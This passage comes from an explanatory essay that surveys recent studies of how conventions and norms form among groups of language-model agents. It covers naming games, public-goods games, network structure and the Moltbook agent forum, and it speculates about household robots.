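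Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that a rule in the experiment's code has agents keep the last name they matched on, which makes later matches more likely. They think disguising the game with unusual symbols wouldn't solve the problem that models may already know it, and that researchers would need a game no model could know. Prior knowledge can also affect how people play, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

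In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that the rule is a standard part of the naming game and can't explain why groups favour one name, because it treats all names alike. They also asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A player who followed the textbook advice for a two-player game would stick to the first name that worked. If everyone did that, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree. They added that a model repeating a known outcome wouldn't abandon an agreed name when a few agents kept using another.

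The original experiments offer some further support. Copies sometimes accepted a loss to lower their partner's score, which textbooks on coordination don't recommend. Groups also developed biases when the names were random six-character strings.

Both sides could be partly right. Human writing is full of people trying to coordinate, and models have probably learned something from it. Training text can explain why a model tries to match its partner, but it less easily explains why a group of models favours M when its members individually don't. Models could learn the practice of forming conventions from people and still form one that no person has followed, just as children who learn from their parents that games need rules can invent a new rule.

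### A comparison with human groups

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open models through several well-known experiments and compared the results with published human data. In the naming game, ten of the twelve formed conventions, six of them as fast as his measurements could detect. In the five of these six for which he had full records, all of the first 20 pairs matched on the first name in the list.

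These agents agreed without negotiating. Every copy saw the ten names in the same order, and the software chose the first name whenever it couldn't read an answer. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, the five models took 75 to 129 turns to agree instead of 50, but chose the same name as before. They were still much faster than the simple agents of the standard game, which needed about 2,076 turns. The copies apparently shared a preference for certain names, which left them little to negotiate. List order can't explain the results of Flint Ashery and colleagues, who shuffled the letters for every player in every turn.

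Bin Tareaf also reports that rewarding agents for choosing *different* names did not reverse convention formation, which he takes as a sign that the finding is robust. But if the agents went on matching when it lost them points, they were following a familiar script, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected.

For seven models, he could estimate how large a committed minority had to be to change a convention. It had to be 20% of the group for two models and 30% or more for the other five, compared with 21 to 25% for humans. The difference between 20% and 21% means little, but the variation between models is consistent with the earlier study.

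His public-goods game comes closer to social norms because agents could punish each other. Four agents each received 20 points per round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool paid every agent 0.4 points, so contributing one left the giver down 0.6 points but raised the group's total by 0.6. People typically start by giving about half and give less as the game goes on. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, and none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start.

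When human players can pay to punish others, contributions rise. Most of the AI models also paid to punish, but contributions fell in four of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. The models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Punishment didn't make the groups in this study keep the norm better, even though punishing others looks like part of holding a norm.

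Small changes in presentation also had large effects. In another game, reversing the order in which two actions were listed reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Larger models might behave differently, though some robots may have to rely on small ones.

### Memory, neighbours and conformity

Robots in different homes wouldn't meet at random. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each able to play only with three neighbours. Some networks had links all across the group, while in others, which the researchers call centralised, many agents belonged to tight clusters with few links between clusters.

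Longer memory left more competing names in use. In the well-mixed networks, agents that remembered two turns matched their neighbours 99.6% of the time at the end, compared with 85.2% for those that remembered ten. With the longer memory, clustered networks settled after 190 turns and well-mixed ones after 615, but the clustered networks usually settled on several names. Agents that linked different clusters matched less often because their neighbours used different names from one another.

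The agents' choices depended more on what their partners had recently done than on which names had earned them points. This resembles Bicchieri's empirical expectation, but the game had no equivalent of her normative expectation, because no agent could expect another to disapprove.

Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, found that groups of ten agents without memory never ended in agreement in 45 runs. When agents could see their recent turns, every group agreed at some point, but groups made up of copies of one Qwen model agreed at the end in only 6 of 18 runs.

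Saab and Abdallah also paired agents in mixed groups by how similar their preferences were. Among agents with memory, 21 of 126 groups ended in agreement. Giving the same participants random partners raised the number to 31, and spreading the conversations more evenly as well raised it to 78. Some mixed groups stayed divided even when different models met often. Neighbours' robots from different manufacturers might therefore keep their own ways of doing things however often they met.

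Conformity helps agents in a naming game, because any name works if everyone uses it. It is riskier when one answer is correct. Saab and Abdallah had agents exchange answers to exam questions, and found that changing who talked to whom affected how right and wrong answers spread but didn't reliably improve accuracy. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert cite other experiments in which models changed their opinions under peer pressure, though some models needed more pressure than others. If several robots in a building agree that the shoe rule has ended, they may have copied one robot's mistake.

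### Agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened to AI agents in late January 2026. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At least a million of the agents had therefore never written a post.

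Many human practices appeared on Moltbook within weeks. Agents set up forums on particular subjects, voted on each other's posts and collected reputation points called karma, using features that people had copied from human social networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the agents that linked the most others, including a self-described culture magazine, a service for tipping other agents and an agent that calls itself "The King of Moltbook". According to press reports cited in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), agents often wrote about "my human". People already used that phrase when writing in the voice of a pet, so the agents could easily have learned it from human text.

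A shared custom would also require agents to influence each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for this influence. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared posts from different days. The average of each day's posts soon barely changed from day to day, but individual posts remained very different from each other. New words and phrases kept replacing old ones, so the site as a whole didn't settle on a vocabulary.

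Li and colleagues report that individual agents hardly changed in response to votes or the agents they talked to. No agent kept a leading position for long, and when asked to name influential figures on the site, agents often made up names. The researchers conclude that what an agent wrote depended mainly on its underlying model or initial instructions.

Their paper is dated 19 February, so it covers only the site's first weeks. Even so, the contrast with the naming game is large, because groups there agreed within a few hundred turns. A naming game has a short list of options and a reward for matching, whereas agents on Moltbook can write about anything and gain little by writing what others write. So contact between agents doesn't seem enough to produce a custom when they have no reason to coordinate.

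It is unclear how much of Moltbook people wrote or prompted. Li and colleagues describe it as having no human users, but agents can have human operators, and many agents work as their operators' assistants elsewhere. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of keys that agents use to post. The report's title calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the site's novelty and speed raise doubts about the data.

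Any single remarkable post is weak evidence of an AI custom, because a person may have asked for it. Owners' instructions could also help explain the finding that agents ignored each other. An agent whose owner told it to advertise a cryptocurrency would keep doing so whatever the others wrote, even if its model could have learned from them.

### What this could mean in a home

None of these studies involved household robots, so applying them to homes is inference. A household robot would mostly meet people, and its context would be full of what they say and do. In a home with four people and two robots, the people make up 67% of the group, which would match or exceed every threshold in the committed-minority table if they never changed their ways. They could also tell the robots what to do, an option no agent in the naming game had.

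Robots could also influence the customs of the people they live with. If a manufacturer's instructions make a robot always call the sitting room "the lounge", the robot acts as a committed agent. In a home with three people, it makes up a quarter of the group, which is about the threshold at which a committed minority can change a human group's convention. That threshold comes from larger groups playing a game, so it may not apply to a family, who can keep using their own word. Still, people adapted their words to ChatGPT about as much as they do to each other, and a robot would be there every day.

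Robots running the same model might behave alike without having met, as Bin Tareaf's agents did when they chose the same name from the start. Thousands of robots could all step to the left on the stairs because their model slightly favours the left. They wouldn't have learned this from each other, though neighbours might take it for a robot custom. If the company retrained its model on recordings from a building where robots had worked out a rule among themselves, that rule could also reach homes with only one robot.

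Robots would be more likely to develop their own conventions where they often have to coordinate with each other, such as when handing over parcels or sharing a lift. If they had long memories, robots in different buildings could keep different rules, and a delivery robot that served several buildings would often get the rule wrong. A family could overrule any of these conventions, but only if it noticed them, so they would probably last longest in matters that people don't see or don't mind, such as which robot goes first on the stairs.
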